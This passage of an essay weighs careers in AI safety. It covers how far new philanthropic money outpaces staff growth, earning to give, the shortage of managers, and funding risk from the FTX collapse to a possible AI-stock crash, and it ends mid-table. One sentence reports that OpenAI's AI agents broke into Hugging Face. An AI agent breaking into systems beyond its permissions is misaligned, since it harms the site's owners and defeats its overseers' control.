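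value of one more worker = ½ × √(money ÷ staff)

If money quadruples and staff stay the same, the value of one more worker doubles, because √4 = 2. If staff double as well, the value rises by only 41%, because √(4 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.41. If staff also quadruple, the value does not change. The gain for a newcomer therefore depends on how much faster money grows than staff.

Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025 were about 44 times what all donors gave in 2017, while the number of people in the field grew about thirtyfold. On this model, one more worker was worth about a fifth more in 2025 than in 2017, since √(44 ÷ 30) ≈ 1.21. If other donors gave another $200 million in 2025, the gain was about 50%. Either gain is modest because the number of people grew almost as fast as the funding.

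Funding may now be growing faster than the workforce. Donors will probably give AI safety at least $1.2 billion in 2026, around twice the 2025 total if the guess about other donors is right. Gertler cites an estimate by two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. If a quarter of these fellows found jobs in the field and nobody left, staff would grow by about half while funding doubled, and one more worker would be worth about 15% more than a year earlier. The quarter is a guess, but even if none of the fellows found jobs, the gain would be only 41%.

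The formula also assumes that new staff are interchangeable with existing staff and productive immediately. But new researchers need supervision, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of posts about the field's hiring needs, finds a good supply of young researchers but a shortage of senior people to mentor them. If that shortage is severe, extra money raises the value of a senior researcher much more than that of a graduate.

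This assumption is hard to reconcile with Anschell's argument about experience, because if newcomers were as useful as experienced staff, joining early would bring no advantage. To hold both views, a supporter of entering now has to make the weaker claim that newcomers are somewhat useful immediately and become much more useful later.

The result also depends on how much weight the formula gives money. The square root weights money and staff equally. If staff matter more, so that output is money to the power 0.3 times staff to the power 0.7, quadrupling money raises the value of one more worker by 52% rather than 100%. If staff also double, the gain is 23% rather than 41%. Nobody has measured the right weights for catastrophic risk work, and they surely differ between an advocacy group and a laboratory that runs expensive experiments. Money also has to be available to spend. Shares that an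 Anthropic employee can't sell until spring won't make a researcher more productive this winter, unless funders spend more now because they expect more later.

### Earning to give against direct work

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Anschell expects it to do less good relative to direct work as funding grows, and the formula gives the same result. If funding quadruples and staff numbers stay the same, an extra dollar does half as much good as before and an extra worker does twice as much.

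The formula also gives a break-even point between working in the field and donating to it. Adding one average worker increases output as much as donating an extra amount equal to the field's average spending per worker. That was $400,000 a year in 2025, when the field had $400 million and 1,000 workers. If donors give $1.2 billion in 2026 and the field has 1,500 workers, it rises to $800,000. Someone who would be an average worker in the field would then have to donate $800,000 a year to do as much good by earning, and someone who would be half as productive would have to donate $400,000.

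The figures are rough, partly because the headcount includes people in governments and companies whom donors don't pay. They still suggest that most people who could get a job in the field and do it well should prefer direct work to donating. Early Anthropic employees are a clear exception, because with the company's match a gift of $200,000 in shares moves $800,000 to charity. People who would struggle to get a job in the field, or would do it poorly, are another exception, since donations help regardless of the donor's talents.

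Anschell estimates that if funding for a cause doubles, the next donation may do only half as much good, a larger drop than the 29% the formula gives when staff numbers are unchanged. But Anschell also names some kinds of giving that large donors can't easily replace. American law caps what each person may give directly to a political candidate, so a billionaire can't replace the contributions of a hundred ordinary donors. Anthropic doesn't match gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations, nonprofits with more freedom than charities to lobby and campaign, and the OpenAI Foundation seems unlikely to fund them. Some of these groups may also want to avoid getting most of their money from Coefficient, for the sake of appearances. A donation made before the large donors start giving can pay for work that would otherwise have had to wait, so someone already earning to give has a reason to donate sooner.

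### Would someone else have done the job almost as well?

The formula assumes that each person who joins the field adds one to its staff. Critics doubt this because a new hire may only displace an applicant who was nearly as good.

The size of the loss depends on what the displaced applicant does next. Suppose the best candidate would do 100 units of work a year and the runner-up 90. If the runner-up leaves the field, hiring the best candidate adds only 10 units. If the runner-up takes another job in the field that would have stayed empty, hiring the best candidate adds the full 100, because the field then has two people working instead of one. New funding makes the second outcome more likely by creating more jobs. Something close to this happened in 2015, when Ó hÉigeartaigh planned to send some of Cambridge's excellent unsuccessful applicants to Oxford, which was also hiring.

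Displacement can also do more damage than the simple comparison suggests. Everyone Cambridge hired in that round was new to existential risk, and most would presumably have worked on something else if rejected. If an applicant already committed to the field had narrowly beaten one of them, and would otherwise have found another way to contribute, the field would have had one fewer person. Committed applicants therefore have some reason to look for work that outsiders are unlikely to do.

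Gertler replies that the second-best candidate is often much weaker than the best, even when hundreds apply, because a few people are far more productive than the rest. In the clearest example, IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Displacement was probably a serious problem for the fellows but a small one for the person hired to help run the programme. Gertler adds that many people who would be good at training and organising never apply for such jobs because they prefer research.

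This evidence comes mostly from employers and from an adviser whose main funder is Coefficient, all of whom benefit when more people apply. Employers also rarely find out how well the runner-up would have done. But the complaint is specific to certain jobs, and an employer who only wanted more applicants would have no reason to say that one of its own programmes had received thousands of applications. So this is fairly good evidence that displacement varies a lot between jobs, but weaker evidence about the average job.

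A similar objection applies to grantmakers, since another funder might have paid for the projects they choose. 80,000 Hours answers that good projects are hard to spot, but it also warns that other funders may have turned down an unfunded project for good reasons, so a new grantmaker who finds one hasn't necessarily found something the others missed. Displacement is less of a concern for founders than for others, because their organisation would often not exist without them, though founders who hire from other groups in the field still cause some displacement indirectly.

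### Is a richer field still neglected?

Many people chose this field because it was neglected, with very little money and few people going to a very important problem. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Can The Existential Risk Of Artificial Intelligence Be Mitigated?* (2015), Bostrom named the control of advanced AI as an area where an extra million dollars or one more very talented person could make a noticeable difference. A million dollars was then as much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent in a year, and is now less than a thousandth of what donors give AI safety annually. If the most useful and easiest work gets done first, the work left for a newcomer today is less valuable.

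The formula leaves this out because it measures output and assumes that every unit does the same amount of good. The case for entering now depends heavily on that assumption. The table shows how the value of one more worker changes when each extra unit does less good than the one before.

| How much good extra output does | Money quadruples, staff unchanged | Money quadruples, staff double |
|---|---|---|
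| Every unit does the same good | Up 100% | Up 41% |
| Total good rises with the square root of output | Up 41% | Down 16% |
| Each doubling of output does the same good | No change | Down 50% |

In the last row, extra money makes workers more productive, but the remaining work loses value at the same rate, so a newcomer gains nothing from the growth in funding. Anschell guesses that doubling the funding halves the value of the next donation, which matches this row. Anyone who accepts both that guess and the formula should conclude that direct work has improved only relative to earning to give. Funding growth alone doesn't establish that direct work has improved in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to leave teaching or medicine for this field.

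The comparison with earning to give is much more secure. An extra worker is worth the same amount in donations in every row of the table, because the falling value of extra output reduces the value of donations and work equally.

Defenders of entering now reply that the problem is growing too. Gertler points out that the AI industry is adding money and staff even faster than AI safety, so AI safety may be more neglected relative to the problem than it used to be. Anthropic alone employs several times as many people as the whole AI safety field did in 2025. This reply is good if a larger industry creates more useful safety work, as when every new model needs testing, but weaker if a larger industry is just harder to influence, because each safety worker can then achieve less. Parts of a well-funded field can also stay neglected, as grantmaking and running training programmes seem to be.

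Nuclear security offers a small test of the argument that workers are more valuable in neglected fields, because its funding fell. The loss of the MacArthur Foundation's grants left the field unable to employ all of its experts, and expertise that nobody can pay for does little good. The loss also made the field more neglected, which by itself should have made each remaining worker more valuable. But at least when money is that scarce, losing it seems to reduce workers' usefulness more than the added neglect increases it.

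## The case that organisations cannot take on newcomers as fast as money arrives

Many employers in the field doubt that an organisation with more money can employ more people, an assumption on which the case for entering now depends. They have plenty of applicants and, increasingly, the money to pay them, but too few experienced people to train and supervise new staff. A large grant can double a nonprofit's budget within weeks, long before the organisation has twice as many good managers.

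Suppose a research group has five senior researchers, and each can properly supervise three juniors, so the group has useful work for 15 juniors. A sixteenth would add very little, however able they are and however much money the group has. A sixth senior researcher would add their own work and make room for three more juniors.

### What employers told MATS

The most detailed evidence comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, foundations and government bodies. Teichman concluded that technical organisations mainly lack senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even when there is money to hire more.

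An organisation that can't spare anyone to train a newcomer looks for people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction. It is also very wary of hiring the wrong person, because a weak hire uses up the supervision it is short of. Employers therefore rely mostly on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. They gave this more weight than qualifications, interviews or even publications, and gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

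An able outsider can therefore fail to get a job because nobody in the field has worked with them or has time to find out how good they are. Fellowships partly solve this, because a mentor watches each fellow work for some months. But several employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week work trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

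The study is limited because MATS chose the organisations using its own picture of the field, and one person did all the interviews, analysis and writing. The report summarises impressions without giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether 20 of the 23 complained about supervision or only eight. Few of the interviews were about policy jobs. MATS also stood to gain from finding that fellowships are essential to hiring, and it was asking for donations when it published. But it did report complaints about the length of fellowships like its own. It also reported an exception to its main finding, which was that some large, established organisations could supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules.

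Teichman also found that AI was making experience more valuable. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers tend to accept it and have to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They expected more demand for people who can choose promising research directions, judge AI output and work well with others. Teichman told a reader that MATS hadn't formally checked the predictions in its similar 2024 report, but that they seemed roughly right. The new forecast may already be too slow, because by May 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two.

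### The missing managers

Organisations are short of experienced managers and operations staff as well as research supervisors. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes two surveys of AI safety employers, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. In both, the hardest jobs to fill were senior management and operations roles, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme manager. People in these roles set up the hiring, pay and management systems that an organisation needs before it can grow. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people want the job.

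The first of these is probably the survey that Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd ran in 2025. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) lists the people that 38 leaders of AI safety organisations had most trouble finding, including great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who know the field. But Barnes drew a much more encouraging conclusion than Teichman did from the interviews. Several leaders said that a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI safety from an introductory course or a fellowship to get a job outside technical research. One to three years of experience was also plenty for policy work.

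The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because Teichman was mostly asking about technical research, which Barnes's encouraging remark excludes. "Experienced" can also mean different things. An operations officer with two good years at a fast-growing startup may need much less supervision than someone with a new doctorate. Both surveys suggest that employers care whether a person can work alone, and years of experience are only a rough guide to that.

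These reports are not all independent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that much of the public information about hiring in the field comes from a few people, above all staff at MATS and Coefficient Giving. They know the field well, but they talk to the same employers and to each other. The post also found almost nothing recent and public about hiring at policy organisations, so the evidence for a shortage of supervisors is good for technical research but thin for policy.

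### Why growth uses up managers' time

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary companies since the 1950s. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), Edith Penrose, an economist who had studied the Hercules Powder Company from the inside, argued that the main limit on how fast a firm can grow is the capacity of its managers (Michie and Oughton, 2024, *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*). A firm can't hire managers who already know it and have learned to work with each other, even if it can buy equipment and recruit strangers with excellent CVs.

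*50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* (Mahoney, 2009) sets out Penrose's argument that a firm's need for experienced managers limits how fast it can grow but doesn't set a maximum size. Only existing managers know the firm well enough to plan its growth. They also have to choose, welcome and instruct new managers, which takes time away from running the firm, and the newcomers become fully useful only after working there for a while. If the firm grows faster than its people can gain this experience, its work gets worse. Once they have gained it, the managers have time to spare again and the firm can grow further.

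80,000 Hours knows of at least one AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. Suppose that each hire takes 150 hours of existing staff's time, including reading applications, interviews, work tests and training, and that a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year.

40 hires × 150 hours = 6,000 hours

40 existing staff × 1,700 hours = 68,000 hours

6,000 ÷ 68,000 = about 9%

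Spending 9% of everyone's time on hiring and training is significant but manageable. If each hire took 400 hours, which is plausible for senior posts, the figure would be 24%. The work is also unevenly shared. Even at the 9% average, if ten of the 40 staff are managers and they do half the work, it takes up about 18% of their year.

The harder problem is managing the newcomers once they arrive. Half of the staff would have been there for less than a year, or more if anyone leaves and is replaced. Ten managers who each looked after three people would now have seven each. To keep to three each, the nonprofit would need 20 managers, so it would have to find ten more that year, either by promoting a third of its non-managers or by hiring people who don't yet know the organisation. Doubling over two years would be much easier. The nonprofit would hire about 17 people in the first year and 23 in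 the second, which at 150 hours each would take less than 4% of staff time a year. The first group could also help to train the second.

The same reasoning gives a rough speed limit for a group of organisations, or for the whole field. Suppose each experienced person can train a certain number of newcomers at a time, and newcomers need some years before they can train others. Then:

fastest yearly growth = (1 + newcomers per trainer)^(1 ÷ years of training) − 1

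With two newcomers per trainer and two years of training, the group triples every two years, which is 73% a year.

| Years before a newcomer can train others | One newcomer per trainer | Two per trainer | Three per trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 200% | 300% |
| Two | 41% | 73% | 100% |
| Four | 19% | 32% | 41% |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that nobody leaves and that everyone is good at training others. Donors' spending on AI safety has probably about doubled this year. The number of useful staff can grow as fast only if newcomers learn very quickly or each trainer takes on several at once. Nobody has measured how quickly newcomers in this field learn or how many of them a trainer can take on.

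### Does the limit show up in real firms?

*Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) supports Penrose, with some qualifications. It followed 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. When a firm's staff grew 10 percentage points faster than usual in one year, its growth was about 4.4 points slower in the next. The slowdown was about 5 points for firms with fewer than 11 employees and 3 points for larger ones. An earlier study of 11,525 Swedish firms also found that fast growth was followed by slower growth.

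This is weaker support for the argument about AI safety than it may seem. The researchers counted employees, so they measured whether firms' growth slowed, not whether their work got worse. Growth may also slow because a firm has filled its vacancies or run out of easy opportunities, without any strain on its managers. The method also compares each firm with its own average over only about four years, so one unusually fast year raises the average and makes the other years look slow. Part of the effect may therefore not be real.

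Acquisitions might get around Penrose's limit, because the buyer gets people who already know how to work together, along with their managers. In the Swedish data, firms that made acquisitions grew faster afterwards. But Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions slightly slowed a firm's other hiring in the following year and helped only after two to four years. Managers also have to spend time combining the two teams before the acquisition frees any of their time.

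AI companies have grown much faster than most of these firms. 80,000 Hours estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have each grown their staff five- to tenfold since 2023, which is 71% to 115% a year if it took three years. So very fast growth is possible with enough money. But these companies can offer very valuable shares to experienced managers from the rest of the technology industry, which a charity can't do. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the companies' work suffered.

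### Resolution and Longview

The largest test of fast growth in AI safety is Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026. It does mathematical and experimental research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In July it received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than the roughly $140 million that Coefficient's whole technical safety team granted in 2025. Alexander Berger called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

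The terms of Resolution's grant suggest that the funder took the limit on growth seriously. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain, while the other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The process took only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant, rather than the usual four to six months.

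Resolution could move this fast because its founders came from two existing teams, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, was the institute's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The members of each team had already worked together, which is experience Penrose thought a firm couldn't buy. But the field gained no senior researchers when they moved, and a government institute lost some. If the Dutch results are any guide, the two teams may also need a year or two to work well as one.

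At its launch, Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Even at a generous $400,000 per person, 80 people would cost $32 million a year, so $160 million would pay for five years at full size. Much of the money will go on computing power, including AI systems that do part of the research. Resolution also pays well above normal nonprofit and university salaries. The grant shows that a good team can use a very large sum, but it creates far fewer openings for newcomers than its size suggests. Resolution is only six months old, so there is no evidence yet about the quality of its work at this scale.

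Longview Philanthropy grew even faster in percentage terms, from 4 grantmakers to 10 in about a year. It also directed more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024, but nobody has published an assessment of whether the new grantmakers' grants were as good as the earlier ones. Coefficient's technical team tripled over a similar period, and the only assessment of its grants is its own, which is favourable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that funders might not be able to grow faster than this without losing quality, but says this is a guess. These cases show that small teams of grantmakers can double or triple in a year without obvious damage. They are weak evidence about whether a 40-person research organisation could do the same, because many more people there would need supervision.

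### Do appeals for talent mislead applicants?

If employers mainly need experienced people, their public appeals for more applicants may waste many people's time. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this complaint in a May 2026 comment on Muehlhauser's post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He is the commenter quoted earlier who could name five organisations able to use another $10 million.

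The complaint began with a question Alexander had asked under an earlier post by Julian Hazell: why didn't charities that needed grantmakers hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them? Alexander understood the answer to be that grantmakers had to be fairly senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. If so, Alexander argued, the advertisements should say so, because otherwise an organisation says "Help, we so desperately need more people", thousands of very smart people put a lot of effort into applying, and the organisation turns out not to want any of them. Mainly for this reason, Alexander had stopped urging suitable friends to apply for such jobs.

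Muehlhauser replied the next day, disagreeing with the premise. Some posts do need years of experience, such as senior jobs or those for experts on China or information security, but people straight out of university can often do general grantmaking jobs. He named four team members who had joined during or just after their studies and had moved large amounts of money and helped set the team's strategy within 18 months. The limit, again, was management. Hazell later rejected Alexander's reading too, writing in *What’s the case for hiring more grantmakers* that grantmakers don't need to be senior.

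Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, and thought new graduates wondering whether they could do the same should know this. Someone also replied asking Muehlhauser to be more specific in future, because the post read like a plea to smart people in general but seemed meant for a much narrower group.

Four people are too few to show that Coefficient prefers particular universities, and Muehlhauser chose them because they had done well. The pattern could come from high standards or a taste for prestige. It could also come from employers' habit, which MATS Research found, of trusting people their colleagues already know, since those colleagues often studied at the same few universities. The four examples answer Alexander's question about age much better than they answer most readers' question about whether someone like them had a chance.

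Muehlhauser was right that Coefficient Giving needed more applications, since it had just extended the deadline for lack of them. But his post gave readers very little information about their odds.

Employers have little reason to be more specific, because applicants put in most of the time. If 1,000 people each spend ten hours applying for ten grantmaking jobs, they spend 10,000 hours in total, or about six years of full-time work. If one of the ten people hired goes on to move $30 million in a year, the employer will think the round was well worth it, and will probably be right. But the 990 people who were turned down got little for their time. An employer could easily reduce this waste by describing a few recent hires and what they had done before they applied, as Muehlhauser did only when challenged. It could also answer short questions. One commenter under the post had asked a couple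 of people at Coefficient for a quick yes or no on whether applying was worthwhile, and had heard nothing back.

### Could new organisations and new managers lift the limit?

Penrose's theory is about a single firm, but a field can also grow by adding firms. Ten new nonprofits with five people each can take on 50 people without straining the managers of existing ones. AI safety has already grown partly this way. The number of people working on it rose about thirtyfold between 2017 and 2025, or roughly 50% a year, and many of them joined organisations that hadn't existed in 2017. Growth of 50% a year is about the rate the table above gives for a field in which each experienced person trains one or two newcomers for two years. This is the best evidence that the shortage of supervisors slows the field's growth but doesn't stop it. It doesn't show that the field could grow by 100% a year.

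Founders of new organisations are often experienced people who would otherwise supervise juniors. Several programmes now help people start AI safety organisations, including Catalyze Impact, Halcyon Futures and Constellation's incubator. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, most applicants to such programmes first need credibility, which they usually earn through a research career. This filters out people who might be better at running an organisation. But the post offers only anecdotal evidence that the field has too few founders. Its guess is that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, and that perhaps only a few of them achieve much.

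Organisations could also raise the limit by having research managers share the supervising. Research managers help researchers plan projects, stay motivated and finish their work. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that they needn't be great researchers and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well. Thousands of people outside the field have these skills. If a research manager took over half of a senior researcher's supervision, the researcher could take on roughly twice as many juniors. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the juniors would still need someone to judge whether their ideas were good.

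Experienced outsiders often fail to get these jobs because employers think they lack "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety and of what the organisation is trying to achieve. Employers have good reasons to want this. For example, a chief operating officer who doesn't understand why colleagues expect AI to transform the world within ten years will struggle to write a budget those colleagues agree with. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, several people interviewed about hiring thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most general jobs in weeks, but a commenter doubted this, at least without a lot of individual mentoring that nobody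 seems to provide.

Some of the shortage may come from where employers look. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of job advertisements, found that leadership roles mostly called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy skills, and that research skills mattered much less. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that a large share of the field's nonprofit leaders are probably current or former researchers. The same post described outsiders with experience of building a field as almost impossible to find. A commenter objected that the environmental movement alone has been doing this work for more than a century, and that tens of thousands of people do similar work in labour, health and religious movements. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no job title or professional network.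 This is a reason for employers to search harder, as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did in 2015.

Money can help with all of this, but it can also move the shortage from one organisation to another. Higher pay may attract a manager who would never have considered a charity, but a rich new employer may find it easier to hire managers from poorer nonprofits. In December 2026, Sharp reported in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* that funders with new AI wealth were looking to hire from nonprofit and global development organisations and were offering far more than those organisations could pay. AI safety benefits when the person comes from global development, but is worse off when a funder hires the only experienced manager at a small safety nonprofit.

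The remaining option is to promote people from within. 80,000 Hours reports that many AI safety organisations have done this because they couldn't find experienced managers who understood their work. Promoting from within weakens the case against hiring newcomers, since the juniors an organisation trains now are its most likely supervisors in two or three years. An organisation that hires only people who need no training saves time this year but will still be short of managers later. This argument is strongest for people who think trainees will have time to become useful, so a director who expects AI to do most research by 2028 has much less reason to spend 2027 training graduates.

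## The case that the money may not last

A newcomer who finds a job despite the shortage of managers still needs an employer who can keep paying them. People who doubt that the new money will last usually point to 2022, when the field's newest large funder collapsed less than nine months after opening, having already changed many people's careers.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had promised to give away most of his fortune. The exchange's Future Fund opened in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps up to $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns* (2022).

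The FTX Future Fund moved quickly. In a June update, it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Staff chose 25 of them, worth $73 million, and another 69 came from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications. The other 168 came from "regrantors", more than 100 people outside the staff whom the fund gave budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. AI projects received $20 million in the four months the update covered, a rate of about $60 million a year, which is more than Open Philanthropy gave AI safety in 2023.

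More than 30 of the grants, from $1,450 to $175,000, helped people train or change careers. In one case, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a Berkeley law student who had a pending offer from a law firm. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and the student went into biosecurity policy instead. The fund gave this as an example of why speed mattered, but it was writing five months before the collapse, too early to know how such choices would turn out.

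Most of the money went to organisations, since the 41 largest grants accounted for $109 million. But almost half of the grants (119) were for less than $50,000. These averaged about $17,000, which is roughly enough to support one person for a few months.

The FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes their open letter, in which they regretted "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Grantees whose grants had been approved but not paid had to find the money elsewhere or stop.

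Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law allows the people winding up a failed company to try to recover gifts it made in the two years before it filed, a period that covered every Future Fund grant because the fund was less than a year old. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed in late 2023 to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. People who had already spent a small grant on rent also had reason to worry, although lawyers were unlikely to pursue such small sums.

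The collapse also hurt people who had never taken FTX money. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and community building that November, then raised its standard for grants. The boom had brought more people into the field, and they now needed support from the remaining funders. If a funder can afford 30 grants and the number of applicants rises from 100 to 150, the success rate falls from 30% to 20%.

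It is unclear how many people had given up other jobs because of FTX. The 30 or so career grants are a poor guide, because some went to students and because organisations with FTX money were also hiring. One informal guess from within the field is that hundreds of people may have made career sacrifices they would not have made otherwise. Nobody has done a survey to settle the question. The field did keep growing, but a headcount can't show whether the people who lost their funding in 2022 found other support or left and were replaced.

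### What the 2021 estimate got right

Career advice before the collapse was much like today's. In July 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, which had about 7,400 active members. The money had grown by 37% a year since 2015, while membership had grown by about 14% in the latest year. Todd concluded that the movement's shortage of people who could run big projects, evaluate grants and think of good ways to spend large sums had probably worsened.

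Todd also warned that FTX might well lose 80% of its value if markets crashed or a rival exchange overtook it, but the actual loss was greater.

Todd illustrated the surplus with deliberately rough numbers. A fortune of $50 billion could pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely, and employing 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $225 million a year, leaving $775 million. FTX's share of the committed wealth was about $18 billion, judging by Todd's figures for the two largest donors. Without it, by the same method, the remaining $32 billion could still pay out $640 million a year, nearly three times the wage bill.

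Despite the wealth committed to the field, organisations felt short of money because donors were giving away only about 1% of that wealth each year. A grantee whose funder has failed has to wait for another donor to make a grant. Dustin Moskovitz, the largest remaining donor, was also losing money. Most of his wealth came from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which lost almost two thirds of its market value in 2022.

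Over a longer period, Todd was right that money would grow faster than the number of people in the field. He expected Good Ventures to give about $1 billion a year fairly soon, and Coefficient Giving now expects to give about twice that in 2026. But someone who joined the field in early 2022 had to stay through two or three lean years before it became much richer, so the growth came too late to help anyone who had to leave in 2023.

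### One funder and one industry

Organisations can lose their funding even when their funder still has money. In early 2025, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which often supplied 80% of an organisation's budget. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, outreach to high schools, and the "rationality community" around the LessWrong forum and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

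Todd guessed that organisations in the excluded categories had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He was a recommender for the latest grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that these organisations had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as others did. The fund gave over $19 million in that round, against a target of $5 million to $15 million, and still couldn't fill all the funding gaps. This happened because one donor had changed its priorities, not because of a crash, and good performance did little to protect grantees that no longer fit those priorities.

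New donors will probably reduce this dependence, but they aren't firmly committed. The Anthropic cofounders can withdraw their pledges. Lightcone Commons, a new platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, helps donors share the cost of projects. They commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. This makes it easier for cautious donors to start giving, but it also means that a grantee can't treat the total from one round as a guide to the next.

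Having more donors also gives less protection if their wealth is all in the same asset. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argued that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on how investors value those companies. Its example was Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Redwood runs largely on a grant from Coefficient.

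Coefficient's money is also partly tied to AI. Cari Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor. Pollard noted that, according to a spokesperson, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so as not to profit from it personally. That makes the stake more likely to go to charity, but its value could still fall if the nonprofit keeps the shares.

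AI companies' staff are worried about this too. In August, The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026) reported that wealth advisers' clients at these companies asked in nearly every meeting what would happen to their money if AI was a bubble, and that many were diversifying. In late October, large technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value as investors questioned the cost of building AI (Butcher, 2026, *Wall St. Bloodbath; VC round parties; UK Budget hangovers*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for about $500 billion of that and had its worst day ever. But Anthropic listed at a record valuation three weeks later, so losses for some AI investors don't always spread to the rest.

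### The chance of an 80% fall

*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is the most direct discussion of this risk. Austin Chen helps run Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. In October 2026 Chen wrote a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy and collected comments from about five people who knew the subject. Chen published the results in November for Funding Strategy Week, a themed discussion on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main website.

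Chen first asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their main rivals were to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who is generally optimistic about AI companies, thought the chance was "not that low". They had got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another commenter thought AI systems were now so good at forecasting that someone should use them to estimate the odds.

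Chen also suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depended heavily on AI, and that perhaps much of the economy did too. A commenter had heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring the whole economy down, but didn't know if that was true. If it is, even donors with no AI shares would have less to give in the year of a slowdown.

These are the quick opinions of about five people, and the only number came from an AI model made by one of the companies in question. Still, 10% is a reasonable figure to plan with. If the risk were 10% in every two-year period, the chance of at least one such fall in six years would be about 27%.

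An 80% fall would have this effect on the earlier illustration, in which the cofounders pay out 5% of their pledge each year and 30% of that goes to catastrophic risks:

$112 billion × 20% = $22.4 billion left

$22.4 billion × 5% × 30% = about $340 million a year

That would pay for about 1,300 jobs instead of 6,700. Ransohoff's $37 billion a year for all causes would shrink to about $7 billion if OpenAI's value fell as far as Anthropic's. But $22.4 billion is slightly more than the cofounders' pledge was worth in January 2026, so a crash on this scale would only undo most of one year's exceptional growth.

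The effect on the field depends on how much other donors give. The table starts with $1.2 billion a year from existing donors, the low end of the estimate for AI safety in 2026, and adds the cofounders' share from the illustration.

| What happens | Existing donors | Anthropic cofounders | Total per year | Jobs at $250,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
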